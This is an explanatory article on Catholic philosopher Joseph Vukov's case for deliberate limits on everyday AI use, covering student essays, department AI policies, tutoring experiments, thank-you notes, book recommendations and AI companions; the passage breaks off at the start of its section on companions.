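# Joseph Vukov on limits to everyday AI use in relationships, work and education

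## Who Joseph Vukov is and why he wants limits on everyday AI use

Joseph Vukov is a Catholic philosopher at Loyola University Chicago, a Jesuit university, who writes and lectures on artificial intelligence (AI) in everyday life. His book *Staying Human in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out less than two years after ChatGPT brought generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, sound or video on request) to the public at large. Vukov advises people, schools and employers to decide deliberately which tasks to hand to AI and which to keep doing themselves, though he does not ask anyone to give up the technology. He thinks that if they don't make these choices deliberately, friendship, learning and personal agency (the ability to make and act on one's own choices) will wear away.

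### Career and roles

Vukov is an associate professor. According to Loyola University Chicago's *Joe Vukov*, he studies how ethics relates to neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, and how science relates to religion. He and the biologist Michael Burns teach a course on problems of the near future and lead a discussion group on science and religion. He has won three teaching awards (in 2019, 2020 and 2025, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Joseph M. Vukov, PhD*). When he began to write about generative AI, student essays were among the first topics he discussed.

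He is also associate director of the university's Hank Center for the Catholic Intellectual Heritage, and much of his public speaking on AI is part of this side of his work. When Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, the centre held a panel two days later, on 27 May 2026, and Vukov spoke on it. Link (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical warns of AI risks* that more than 1,000 registered guests attended online.

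In a third role, Vukov belongs to the AI Research Group, whose North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists work under the auspices of the Holy See's Centre for Digital Culture. Straus (2026), in *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?*, traces the group to about 2018, when Pope Francis asked Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop in the Roman Curia, to find out who was building AI, who was studying it and where serious ethical work was going on. Tighe's visits to American Catholic universities led to the group. Its second book, *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Scherz and Green with the group as a whole, is about whether people will keep making their own choices or leave them to AI, a concern close to Vukov's own. Because the book is a collective work, it is not reliable evidence of what he in particular thinks. His membership also doesn't make his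 advice about thank-you notes and book recommendations Church teaching.

### The 2024 book

*Staying Human* was Vukov's third book, after *Navigating Faith and Science* (2022) and *The Perils of Perfection* (2023), which dealt with technologies for enhancing human beings. He wrote it for general readers, in ten chapters he hoped were short enough to read on a lunch break or during a toddler's nap. In the introduction, Vukov sets out to work out which "everyday tasks and hassles" people can cede to an algorithm and which they must keep. His examples include personal correspondence, office routines, fitness tracking and running a household, and he thinks reflection on such "little things" may matter more than reflection on large-scale adoption.

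Most of the chapters, however, concern human nature. After an explanation of how AI works and a chapter on ethics, Vukov discusses Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, and functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The next chapters cover simulated realities and embodied experience, and the last two cover the human person and what a more human future would look like. Vukov gives human nature this much space because of a puzzle he states at the outset. People who read an AI's poem or email often feel that something is missing, even when the imitation is good. If a human being were simply a producer of such things, a good imitation ought to be enough. Vukov therefore wants an account of the human person that explains the feeling, and he expects it to help with the question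 about tasks.

### His account of the human person

That account is the traditional Catholic one, in which a human being is body and soul together. In a 2024 interview with The Tablet, a Catholic newspaper in Brooklyn, Vukov mostly emphasized the body. In his view, the body is an essential part of who someone is, not something the real person sits inside like a driver in a car. Human intelligence is therefore the intelligence of a creature with a body. Philosophers call this view embodiment.

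Vukov gave a fuller list in a November 2025 lecture. According to St. John's University's *Staying Human* (2025), he said that human intelligence includes embodiment, relationality, an orientation toward truth, and the capacity to will, choose and desire. "Relationality" means that people think and become who they are among other people. By an orientation toward truth, he means that a person who thinks about something is trying to get it right, so that their thinking matches reality. The same elements appear in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued that January. Vukov cites the note in his talks.

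Catholics have long called human beings rational animals, but Vukov told The Tablet that the tradition takes care never to measure anyone's value by their intelligence. On this view, a newborn or a person with advanced dementia has the same dignity as anybody else because that dignity comes from God. A machine that beat people at every test of intelligence would therefore not lessen their worth, and the case for limits on AI does not depend on people staying smarter than machines.

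Vukov thinks people who are not Catholic, or not religious at all, can accept this view. He says in the book that it is "readily available for others to adopt", and he has repeated the point in lectures since. *An Asian Reading of "Antiqua et Nova"* (Travagnin, 2026) gives him some support, finding parallels in Buddhist and Confucian thought to the Vatican note's treatment of intelligence and relationality as defining features of being human. But the overlap is limited to relationships, and most Buddhist schools deny that there is a lasting self, let alone a created soul.

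Some of Vukov's reasons apply only to readers who believe in the sacraments. In a talk at the University of Pennsylvania in autumn 2025, covered in CatholicPhilly's *As AI ascends, humans must keep it real* (2025), he argued that God meets Catholics in the sacraments, that the sacraments meet them in their humanity, and that people who live in less human ways will find it harder to appreciate the sacraments. His everyday advice requires only the claims that people live through their bodies, that they depend on one another, that some things are worth doing in person, and that nobody's value depends on outperforming a machine. An atheist can accept all of these, though she will have to ground equal human worth in something other than God. She can also leave open what, if anything, goes on inside a chatbot, because the advice is based on what happens to the person who hands over the task.

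### Neither rejection nor enthusiasm

From the start, Vukov has taken a position between embracing AI fully and rejecting it. He writes that people in a new era are tempted to charge forward or to retreat into a more comfortable past, and he calls both strategies too easy. He told The Tablet that AI is not intrinsically evil and that everyone will have to embrace it to some degree. In his view, asking whether to accept or reject AI would soon make as little sense as asking the same about the internet. He would rather ask which uses are acceptable, and for a few he has a firm answer. He says, for example, that the Church should not have language models write its homilies.

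Vukov draws on history to defend his openness to AI. In the lecture that St. John's University reported, he pointed out that Catholics built cathedrals, which were the advanced engineering of their day. AI, in his view, is a tool, and people have always used tools for good and bad ends; the first people to sharpen flints used them to cut hides and to kill each other. In an interview at the College of the Holy Cross, which Swanson (2025) published in *How to Stay Human*, he went further, saying that using AI can be "even a moral good" when it serves human ends. His examples were healthcare, navigation and drudgery, where people might spend the time saved on others. He added that eliminating work does not always mean eliminating drudgery, since there is dignity in being able to do a job.

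In the same interview, Vukov rejected one argument for never using AI. He takes AI's environmental harm seriously, but he said that if it were reason enough never to use AI, it would also rule out cars and air conditioning. This is a good reply to the argument for total abstention, but it doesn't answer the more modest argument that the harm is a reason to use AI less, which someone could also make about cars.

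Vukov wants limits on everyday AI use because he thinks small harms add up, even if most uses are innocent on their own. In *Amid challenges to 'Stay Human,' expert says Pope Leo got faith*, a June 2026 interview with Crux Now, he granted that it would be strange to call it a sin to take a recommendation from Amazon. Yet each such convenience takes away a little agency, or a little of a relationship, and leaves people "just a little bit less human". Since no single use is the wrong one, banning a particular act won't solve the problem. He therefore speaks of discernment, a Catholic term for judging case by case, which he applies to where a technology belongs in one's life. For the same reason, he told The Tablet in 2024 that he recommended small personal acts of resistance.

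Vukov's argument depends on a factual claim, and his own remarks at Holy Cross show where it could fail. Small concessions add up to a loss only if people do not spend the time they save on something better. By Vukov's standards, someone who lets software sort the household bills and spends the hour saved walking with a neighbour has come out ahead. An account of human nature cannot settle whether people actually use the time that way.

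### Two kinds of reason for keeping a task

In the opening chapter of the book, Vukov gives examples that support two different reasons for keeping a task rather than giving it to AI, but he doesn't separate them. The first is that the AI's output is worse than what a person would produce. The second is that doing the task oneself has value, however good the AI's output is. The difference affects how well his advice will hold up, because only the first reason weakens if AI output improves.

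His example of bad output is a poem. While writing the chapter, Vukov asked ChatGPT for some short verses about nostalgia for a simpler time. It returned four rhymed stanzas called "Yearning for Simpler Days", in which memories gleam and an ember glows in the heart. He allowed it one or two good moments. For the rest he found the lines clichéd and the rhymes predictable, and he could make no sense of a longing for "the path that goes". (Where, he wondered, does it go?)

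He attributes the failure to how ChatGPT was trained. Earlier in the chapter he describes a simple program that learns to sort photographs of a puppy from photographs of mountains. A programmer gives it many labelled pictures. It sorts them at random at first, receives feedback on each attempt, and adjusts itself over many rounds until it sorts well. It can do only that job. Vukov argues that ChatGPT is a vastly larger case of the same thing. Its makers trained it to produce text that looks as if a human wrote it, so it produces text that looks like a poem or a recipe, with no guarantee that the poem is any good or the dish is worth eating.

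The explanation was too simple even when he wrote it. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's judgements of which of its answers were better, so the company was aiming for more than text that looked human. If training can reward quality directly, the dull poem shows how far the training had got by then rather than a limit on what it can achieve.

Vukov lists letters of recommendation among the things ChatGPT does well, since it can write one in seconds where a teacher takes hours. Then he adds, in brackets, that any students reading should not worry, because he wrote theirs "the old-fashioned way". He does not say there why they might have worried. It is probably because a student who asks a teacher for a letter is asking for the teacher's attention and judgement, and a teacher who delegates the writing may never give them. The worry can hardly be that the letter would be clumsy, since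 he has just praised ChatGPT's work. A few lines later he imagines someone opening a thank-you note and wondering whether Cousin Magnus really wrote it, a doubt that would hurt even if the note were perfectly worded.

The objection to writing recommendation letters with a chatbot is partly about output. A selection committee wants to know what the teacher observed in the student, and a chatbot that has only a name and a transcript can't supply that. A teacher could solve this problem by typing in detailed notes, but no improvement in the software would replace the hours spent thinking about the student.

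In the book, Vukov rates ChatGPT's essays as "solidly B-level" and its poetry as "not great". He also mentions Sora, the video generator OpenAI unveiled in February 2024, so he was judging the systems of about that time. By late 2026, AI can write philosophy that passes for professional work. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that peer-reviewed journals have published AI-written articles, at least one of them knowingly, and that some journals have been struggling with a flood of AI-generated submissions. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Weinberg quotes in *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026), describes a world in which AI can produce "a superficially-plausible philosophy paper" in a single attempt. The word "superficially" leaves room for doubt about depth, and the number of submissions isn't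 evidence of their merit. Even so, AI writing in Vukov's own discipline has moved well beyond a B-level undergraduate essay in under three years.

This kind of progress weakens arguments against using AI that rest on the quality of its output. Anyone who decided in 2024 to write their own essays or verses because ChatGPT's were poor now needs to reconsider, and may need to do so again next year. Vukov seems to have seen that such arguments were not enough. According to St. John's University, he said in his November 2025 lecture that he did not think AI's bias, its misinformation or its failure to replicate human intelligence were grounds for not using it.

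Reasons based on the value of the activity itself still hold as AI improves, because they never depended on AI doing the task badly. Even a better letter-writing program does not give a student a teacher's attention. But it does make that attention harder to justify by its results. In 2024, a teacher who gave up some hours to write the letter by hand could expect it to be more personal. As the software improves, the same hours make less difference to the letter, so the teacher has to believe that they were worthwhile in themselves.

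## Student writing and classroom tools, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Vukov and the biologist Michael Burns wrote an article for America Magazine, a Jesuit publication, about what to do about a chatbot that can write a student's essay. Many of their colleagues were worried about this, but Vukov and Burns called the worries "largely overblown".

Vukov and Burns could see why ChatGPT would tempt students. They wrote that it could produce a "not-horrible" analysis of Romanticism in *Frankenstein*, compare Descartes with Kant or summarize how DNA replicates, and they imagined a student facing a mountain of homework and another all-nighter. In defence they offered only two questions in brackets: couldn't teachers trust their students more than this, and didn't teachers themselves use technology to be more efficient? The passage is a single paragraph in the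 introduction to an interview about whether a Google chatbot was sentient, so it is more an aside than a worked-out position. Vukov and Burns then warned that using AI would take careful discernment "lest we slip into problematic habits".

Troy Jollimore, a philosopher and poet at California State University, Chico, once trusted that he and his students were engaged in a common intellectual pursuit. In an essay excerpted in Daily Nous' *A Philosopher's Reflections on Teaching in a World with AI*, he wrote that a few semesters of AI-generated papers had "obliterated" that faith. He found that a clear ban in the syllabus, frequent reminders and heartfelt pleas did little to reduce students' enthusiasm for using AI. His account is one teacher's impression, based on papers he judged to be machine-written, and does not include a rate of cheating. One reader objected that students had always skipped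 the reading and put off the work, and that chatbots only made this visible. Another replied that a long-standing problem can still get much worse, comparing it to a tripling in the number of problem drinkers.

The comparison with teachers is weak for a different reason. A teacher who has software draft an announcement wants the announcement, but undergraduates aren't assigned essays comparing Descartes and Kant because anyone needs the essays. The philosopher Jamie Dreier made the same point in that discussion with an example from engineering. A firm can reasonably use Mathematica for a difficult calculation, but a student who uses it to solve differential equations set for homework is cheating.

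### What Vukov tells students about essays

Vukov was more definite with students by the time of the 2024 book, in which he describes teaching them what ChatGPT can and cannot do. He writes that it does "a bang-up job" of producing text that looks like a college essay, but that its makers did not train it to convey accurate information, include personal reflection, or demonstrate creative and reflective thinking, all of which he says an excellent essay should do.

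This was useful advice to a student in 2024, but whether it gives a lasting reason to write one's own essays depends on the item. The point about accuracy concerns the quality of the output, and it was already weaker a year later. A commenter on Jollimore's essay described how to get a good paper out of the models of early 2025 by uploading the assigned articles and lecture slides for the model to cite, asking it to write like a student, and having it compose one section at a time. Another reader replied that this takes someone who already knows what a good paper looks like, and that most undergraduates don't know this. A third, who teaches philosophy, had just marked an exam that supports the reply. The question was about David Lewis's paper on truth in fiction. The student, probably using a hidden phone or smartwatch, handed in an answer about counterfactual conditionals and modal realism,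 which Lewis also wrote about, and knew too little to see that it was irrelevant.

Better models make that kind of mistake less often. They also weaken the point about creative thinking, if creative thinking means only that the essay contains a fresh idea.

Personal reflection is different. A chatbot can write a convincing paragraph about how reading Kant changed a student's mind about lying, and it may be better than what the student would have written, but it is false if the student's mind never changed. Similarly, an essay demonstrates a student's thinking only if the student did the thinking. Vukov presents all of these as things ChatGPT was not trained to do, but no amount of training would let it do a student's reflecting for them. His reason depends on the student doing the activity, but he states it as a claim about what ChatGPT can produce.

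"I don't actually need the essays," Jollimore writes, since he has plenty to read already. He sets long assignments, with a draft, feedback and a revision, because the work turns the student into an educated person. He also doubts that in-class writing can replace them, because it does not allow the sustained concentration that a polished piece needs. Eddy Nahmias, a philosopher who planned to have his ethics students debate the question, included a social reason in a list he drew up. A student who hands her essay over to a chatbot does not find out what she thinks about an important issue, and neither do her teacher and classmates.

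Most of these reasons concern what the activity does for the student, so they can be partly tested. If students who write or practise with AI can think just as well unaided afterwards, much of Jollimore's case for doing the work alone fails. Nahmias's point about students finding out what they think and letting others know it would still hold.

### Classroom tools

Vukov has welcomed new technology in his own teaching. Loyola University Chicago's *Bridging ethics and technology* describes how he and Burns gave students virtual reality headsets in 2022 and held class in the metaverse for a day. The students discussed the technology while using it, met members of an interfaith virtual church, and afterwards considered whether such a place is good for building community and what it offers people too ill for ordinary social life. Vukov likewise asks students what counts as good or poor use of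 ChatGPT, what it is helping with, and what it is taking from them. In 2023 the National Endowment for the Humanities gave the two professors a two-year grant of almost $150,000 to turn this teaching into a curriculum.

In his November 2025 lecture at St. John's University, Vukov said that companies were pitching a great many AI products to universities, and he suggested that "some of those might actually be correct pitches". There might be applications in higher education, he said, that "in a substantive way, make our lives better". In the university's report of the lecture, he did not name a product, endorse a particular use or say whose lives he meant, so his remark could apply to a tool that handles a professor's scheduling as well as one that helps a student understand Kant. He also warned about efficiency and unequal access.

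In March 2026 Vukov was the guest on Baylor University's teaching podcast, in an episode called "Teaching Human in the Age of AI". According to Loyola University Chicago, his department, philosophy, planned to launch a joint minor in AI and human flourishing with the computer science department in autumn 2026. The minor is a university programme and is not evidence of his personal views.

At most, Vukov has added reasons for care since 2023 to a view he had not retracted. His tone about cheating, at least, was the same a year later. In the article, he and Burns described the "hand-wringing" of colleagues and administrators, and the first sentence of the book's first chapter mentions "hand-wringing academic administrators" and their policies. The book's introduction puts college essays first in a list of formerly human areas that AI is overrunning. That is a graver description than "overblown"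 would suggest, but Vukov does not withdraw the earlier verdict there. At St. John's he was answering a different question, about tools that universities buy. He did not set out a rule for his own students' essays in the article, the book's opening chapter or the reported lecture.

### A ban and its alternatives

Other philosophers have been stricter. In November 2026 the philosophy department at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, forbade the deliberate use of AI in its courses "in any capacity and for any purpose". *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use* (Weinberg, 2026) gives the text of the policy, which bars students from using AI to write, edit, summarize the reading, brainstorm, compile a bibliography or prepare for an oral examination. The faculty voted for it unanimously. Shane Ewegen, one of the professors, said they had wanted to avoid having six conflicting AI policies.

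The best reason Trinity's philosophy department gives for its rule is that philosophy should cultivate the ability to think, read, write, speak, reason and live ethically, and the department holds that AI undermines all of these. If that is right, an AI summary of the reading does as much damage as an AI-written essay, because working out what a difficult page means is part of the training. The department also has an answer to the question Vukov and Burns asked about teachers. Ewegen told Weinberg that the rule currently covers the faculty too, that none of them use AI or want to, and that they would invite any new colleague to revise the rule with them.

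Readers pointed out that the department cannot enforce such a rule. Others replied that students still learn from it what their teachers expect, and that it may change what they regard as normal. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, has much the same hope. In *How to Justify an AI Ban in Your Classroom* (2025), he says he does not want to be "a cop in the classroom". He keeps penalties, but he also wrote his students an essay of more than 12,000 words on why they should do the work themselves. He tells those who say they will need AI skills to find a job that if using AI were all a job required, employers could hire anyone and would pay accordingly. He adds that philosophy courses don't teach spreadsheets either. His approach keeps some of the trust that Vukov and Burns asked for, but assumes that students need to hear the reasons first.

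Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher, made the best argument against a total ban in his reply to Lin's post. He compared such a ban to banning machines from a gym. Some gyms sensibly offer only free weights, but a well-designed machine can exercise a muscle that free weights hardly reach, provided the client still does the hard work. He added that the trainer may use a machine to put the weights away, which explains better than Vukov and Burns did why a teacher's shortcuts can be harmless. Michael Gorman thought a ban on forklifts was the right comparison, and a regular gym-goer remarked that many people use the machines wrongly.

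Some teachers already take an approach like Easwaran's. Burns builds a biology course around ChatGPT, using his knowledge of evolution and the brain to explain how developers create and train such models, and showing students where it starts to make things up. Will Behun told students in his class on AI and ethics when and how much they could use chatbots. He then saw far fewer obviously AI-generated papers, though he admitted that students might just have become better at fooling him. Vukov and Burns taught virtual reality by having students try it out together in order to criticize it. Under Trinity's rule, a philosophy class could not do the same with a chatbot.

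Philosophy departments have adopted various policies that fall between banning AI and encouraging it. Edinburgh's has a default policy that instructors can replace with their own, according to Daily Nous' *Does Your Department Have an AI Policy?* (2026). At the University at Albany, the philosophy department's rules for theses, set out in News For Wombats' *Our AI policy* (2026), forbid students to have AI write any of the text, format the citations or correct a whole section at once. Students may use a tool that suggests changes to a sentence if they accept or reject each suggestion and declare that they used the tool. The department could not agree about using AI for brainstorming and wrote more guarded guidance on it.

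Albany's approach is the closest of these to what Vukov calls discernment, since the test for each use is whether the student is still making the decisions. Trinity's approach does not obviously conflict with discernment, because a department can consider the matter carefully and conclude that AI has no place in its courses. Vukov's willingness to listen to some sales pitches does not commit him to saying that every classroom should adopt AI.

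### Two experiments on learning with AI

Researchers have begun to measure whether a chatbot in a course is more like an exercise machine or a forklift. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Over four mathematics sessions, the researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways after the teacher had reviewed a topic: with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or with a tutor built on the same model. Teachers had supplied the tutor with the correct solutions and common mistakes, and the researchers had instructed it to give hints without revealing the answer. All the pupils then sat an exam without help.

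During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than pupils with books alone, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the books-only group. These figures are percentages of the books-only group's score, not percentage points. The tutor group did about as well on the exam as the books-only group, so the tutor's hints prevented the harm but did not improve exam scores.

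The researchers had given these pupils the chatbot, so using it was not cheating. The pupils still learned less, and they did not realize it. This counts against the 2023 reassurance, because even students a teacher trusts completely can learn less when they use AI as they please. It supports the warning about habits that Vukov and Burns added to that reassurance.

*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues, 2025) reports that students in an introductory physics course at Harvard learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than in class. Each of the 194 students learned one topic at home with the tutor and another in a class where students worked through problems together with instructors' help. The two halves of the course did this in opposite order. The tutor led students through one step at a time, using worked solutions that the teaching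 staff had written. On tests straight after the lessons, the median gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class. The researchers estimated the effect at between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a teaching experiment. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with an hour in class.

Trinity's claim that AI undermines thinking is therefore too broad if it covers every design and every subject, and Vukov had reason to say that some of the pitches might be correct. But a vendor's chatbot that just answers questions is closer to the one that did harm in Turkey. Both experiments used GPT-4. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes but also make it easier to skip the work, so either effect may be larger or smaller now.

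Neither team tested essays or followed students long enough to see whether the gain or the loss lasted. Both tutors also depended on solutions written by teachers. Unlike a physics problem, an essay on whether it is ever right to lie has no such solution, and steering every student towards a model answer would defeat the purpose of setting it. The experiments did not measure whether students had come to hold views of their own. Nahmias wants his students to find this out, and Vukov was asking for such views when he put personal reflection on his list.

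## Personal habits, friendship and AI companions, 2024 to 2026

Vukov advises people to turn down some AI help even outside the classroom, where tasks are not usually set as training and letting AI write an email or choose a novel breaks no rule and cheats no one. In an August 2024 interview, in the Catholic Herald's *Rise of AI is ‘evangelical moment’ for Catholicism* (2024), he said that the key to staying human was to make "quiet personal acts of resistance" when AI promises to make small things easier. He said people should make a decision or write a thank-you note or email themselves, rather than cede these tasks to "what some AI tells me to do".

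The advice about email makes most sense for messages in which the reader cares who is writing. The thank-you note is the easiest example to defend because, like a teacher's letter of recommendation, it matters partly as a sign of the writer's attention. An email confirming a dentist's appointment has no such meaning, and it is hard to see what anyone loses by letting software write it.

Vukov also counts the erosion of trust among AI's threats to staying human. *Does AI Make You Less Human?*, an episode of a Jesuit podcast, illustrates this with a trick from ChatGPT's early days, when a presenter would read out an introduction and then reveal that ChatGPT had written it. The episode's host wrote the introduction unaided, but points out that the audience could not be sure. This doubt can also hurt people who never use AI, because once enough people send machine-written thank-you notes, a note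 that someone laboured over may look machine-written too.

Another reason to write the note is that it makes the writer pay attention to the recipient. A nephew who takes five minutes to thank his aunt for a scarf spends that time thinking about her. Vukov does not give this reason in the 2024 interview, so it is an inference from his example. Brett Robinson, who also speaks on technology and human life, makes a similar connection. The University of Illinois' *Spring 2026* (2026) describes his February 2026 talk on how small acts of resistance, including experiments in digital fasting, can nurture deeper attention and shared life. Like Vukov, Robinson does not propose rejecting technology.

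### Why Vukov draws no red lines

In the same interview, Vukov admitted that his advice is hard to follow, partly because there are no "red lines in the sand" that it would be horribly wrong to cross. He prefers to ask what kinds of humans people want to be and whether AI fits into that life.

A rule would have to permit or forbid particular acts, but the same act can be harmless in one life and harmful in another. A shop manager who has AI draft forty replies to customers may lose nothing, while a man who has it draft his monthly email to his brother may be neglecting the relationship. A rule against AI-drafted email would needlessly burden the manager, and a rule allowing it would not address the possible harm to the brothers' relationship. Asking what kind of person one wants to be directs attention to habits. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle similarly hold that people become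 generous or brave by repeatedly acting that way.

The question gives little guidance in particular cases, as Vukov's remarks about navigation show. CatholicPhilly reported that in his autumn 2025 talk at the University of Pennsylvania, he suggested that people find their way without GPS, even if the prospect is daunting or frustrating. In his earlier interview at the College of the Holy Cross, he had listed navigation among the uses of AI that can be morally good. These remarks are consistent if he draws no red lines. A driver taking a sick child to hospital in an unfamiliar city should use GPS, while someone who still needs it to reach the library after ten years in a town might switch it off.

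But neither remark explains how to tell such cases apart. The quality of the directions can't be the test, because GPS usually gives better ones. One test that fits Vukov's emphasis on embodiment is whether finding the way oneself would restore something worthwhile, such as knowing one's own streets or stopping to ask a neighbour. Vukov says only that people must be intentional about it.

### Asking a friend for a book

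His other, more developed example from the Pennsylvania talk was book recommendations. He granted that Amazon's are "very good", but said that people will sometimes have to keep asking a friend anyway because they want to maintain the friendship.

Amazon's software uses records of what a customer and many others have bought or viewed to predict what she might buy next. It covers far more books than any friend has read and is available at any hour. Its suggestions may well suit her better than a friend's, but it gives her only a title.

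When a woman asks a friend to recommend a book, he supplies a title too, perhaps a worse one. He may know that her father has just died, or that she never finishes long novels, and he can say why he thought of her when he read the book. He might lend her his copy. A few weeks later he will want to know what she made of the ending, and she may tell him she hated it. By asking, she shows him that she values his judgement, and next time he may ask her.

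If she stops asking him for book recommendations, she still gets books to read, so she may not notice a loss at first. Then they stop talking about how the books end, and she has one less reason to call him. He no longer hears that his opinion matters to her, and each knows a little less about what the other is thinking. Two people who also share a choir and a school run will hardly notice, but if books were most of what they talked about, the friendship could end without a quarrel.

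In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius says that the best kind of friendship is good for its own sake. This begins to answer a possible objection, that asking a friend for a recommendation one doesn't need is a kind of pretence. A person who asks in order to keep the friendship is using the book for the sake of the friend. But she does have to want the answer, because a friend who learned that she had listened politely and then bought Amazon's choice would have reason to feel used.

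She could also take Amazon's suggestion and discuss it with him afterwards. Vukov's example doesn't rule this out, as long as Amazon's recommendations don't replace the friend's.

### The argument from small losses

In his June 2026 interview with Crux, Vukov put such examples into a general argument. He said that staying human was becoming more difficult as AI "slipped into all of these different corners of our lives". Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

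1. AI enters people's lives through many choices that are morally innocent taken one at a time.
2. Each choice takes away a little of a person's agency, relationships or way of relating to the world.
3. Agency, relationships and contact with the world are part of what it is to live a human life.
4. The small losses add up, and nothing else makes up for them.
5. People who accept every offer therefore become less human, even though no single acceptance was wrong.

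Vukov concludes that, in practice, people can't always say yes. His conclusion is easier to accept as he put it in the Pennsylvania talk, where he spoke of more and less human ways of living. In that form, people live less of a human life but keep their full worth, since his view of human dignity rules out reading "less human" as "worth less".

The second premise is too broad. A spam filter saves its owner thousands of small decisions a year, and it is hard to believe that she had more agency when she deleted the messages by hand. Vukov can instead say that handing over many decisions reduces a person's agency. The argument still works with this weaker premise, but people then have to work out which decisions those are.

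He does not state the fourth premise, that small losses accumulate, and it is the most doubtful. A reader who takes one suggestion from Amazon and asks her friend the next time has probably lost nothing by the end of the year. Losses accumulate when relying on a tool once makes it easier to rely on it again or harder to do without it. A driver who always follows GPS directions never learns the streets, so she still needs directions the next day, and a friend whom nobody asks for suggestions may stop offering them. The premise is therefore more plausible for skills and friendships than for isolated conveniences.

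The philosopher Warren Quinn described a more extreme case of the same structure in 1990. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may turn it up by a step too small to feel, in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Each step seems worth taking, yet he ends up in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money. Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point beforehand and keep to it. This supports Vukov's advice to decide deliberately where AI belongs, since a person who judges each offer separately may accept them all. Most of Vukov's examples are easier to reverse, however. For example, a person can go back to calling a friend about a book if the friend still wants to hear from them.

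Freed time could also make up for the losses, as Vukov allows when he suggests spending it on others. Online shopping and satellite navigation spread between 2003 and 2020, but whatever time they saved did not, on average, go to friends. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* cites a University of Rochester study that found that the average American's time with friends fell from an hour a day to 20 minutes over those years, while time alone rose from 4.75 to 5.5 hours. The figures do not show that technology caused the decline, and ending the comparison in the first year of the pandemic probably exaggerates it. They do suggest that people who hand over a task to make time for friends need to plan how to spend it.

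### People who need the help

Vukov's advice about notes suits people who write easily. Others might send nothing without AI, such as a nurse who wants to thank a colleague in a language she is still learning, a man with dyslexia who has put off writing to an old friend for years out of embarrassment, or a woman who cannot use her hands and relies on software to finish her sentences. For them, the second premise of Vukov's argument is false, because the help adds to their agency and relationships.

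Vukov doesn't discuss writers who need AI's help in the Catholic Herald or Crux interviews, but his position can accommodate them. He has no rule against AI-assisted notes, so he doesn't need to make an exception. If the purpose of resisting AI is to protect agency and relationships, he has no reason to resist help that serves both. His emphasis on the body also supports accepting such help, because bodies differ and many people need aids to speak or write.

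If the nurse drafts the note in awkward English and has AI correct it, she has still thought about her colleague. But the same software will also come up with the sentiments for her if she asks it to "write something nice". The University at Albany's philosophy department drew a similar line in its rules for theses. The colleague might prefer the awkward draft, though that is easy to say for people who aren't judged by their grammar.

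DeLashmutt (2026), in *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*, grants that North Atlantic fears about AI are justified but argues that institutions with fewer inherited resources show why resistance "can also be a luxury". Individuals also need resources to resist AI, since asking a friend for a book requires a friend who reads, and driving without GPS requires the time to recover from a wrong turn. Vukov can answer that discernment will lead to different choices in different circumstances. For a single parent with two jobs, his advice may then amount to permission to use AI's help with a clear conscience.

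### Simulated friendship in the 2024 book

In *Staying Human*, Vukov also considers friendships conducted through technology. An excerpt from the book in Church Life Journal, *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded*, begins with a machine imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick that gives its users whatever experiences they most want. Users can never leave, and they believe that everything is really happening. In Vukov's version, the machine costs almost nothing and users' families may plug in too. When he teaches the example, one or two students in a class say they would plug in, and the rest are horrified.

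Nozick gave three reasons for refusing. People want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them, to be certain kinds of people, and to have contact with a deeper reality. Vukov agrees but thinks there is a more basic reason. He argues that anyone who believes simulated experience could satisfy a human being must think people are really immaterial beings whose bodies and surroundings don't matter. He calls this view Gnosticism, after an ancient religious movement, and compares human beings with angels. An angel, as a pure intellect, would miss nothing by never hiking through a forest, but human beings have bodies, and a good life for them includes being with other people in person.

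He applies this to two friends. A friendship with "@VRSteve", formed in virtual reality, "can never replicate an evening around a bonfire with real-life Greg". But Vukov also says that people can build relationships through digital platforms, and he owns a headset and has made friends over Xbox games. He takes seriously the philosopher David Chalmers's point that people in ordinary virtual reality make real choices, whereas Nozick's machine only plays them a script.

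Vukov relies heavily on his students' horror, which may have another source. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported in 2010 that when he asked students to imagine they had been in such a machine all along, nearly half preferred to stay. Some of the usual reluctance may therefore come from attachment to the life one already has. This weakens the appeal to gut reactions but doesn't refute the view that people need bodily company.

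Vukov was still working on these themes in autumn 2026. Baylor University announced that he would give a lecture titled *Reclaiming Reality* (2026) on 6 October, about AI's challenge to Christian belief and practice. The title refers to the lecture, not a new book, and Loyola University Chicago still lists *Staying Human* as his latest book. The lecture is meant to address how Christians should respond to AI, but the announcement includes none of his arguments.

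### AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. In *Cruel Companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) note that services such as Replika, Nomi.ai and Character.ai report millions of users, and that people also turn to general chatbots such as ChatGPT for comfort. Common Sense Media estimated that 52 per cent of US teenagers interact with companions at least a few times a month, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). Far fewer call them friends. In *Can an AI Be Your Friend?*, Arnet (2025) reports survey results that put the figure at 9 per cent.

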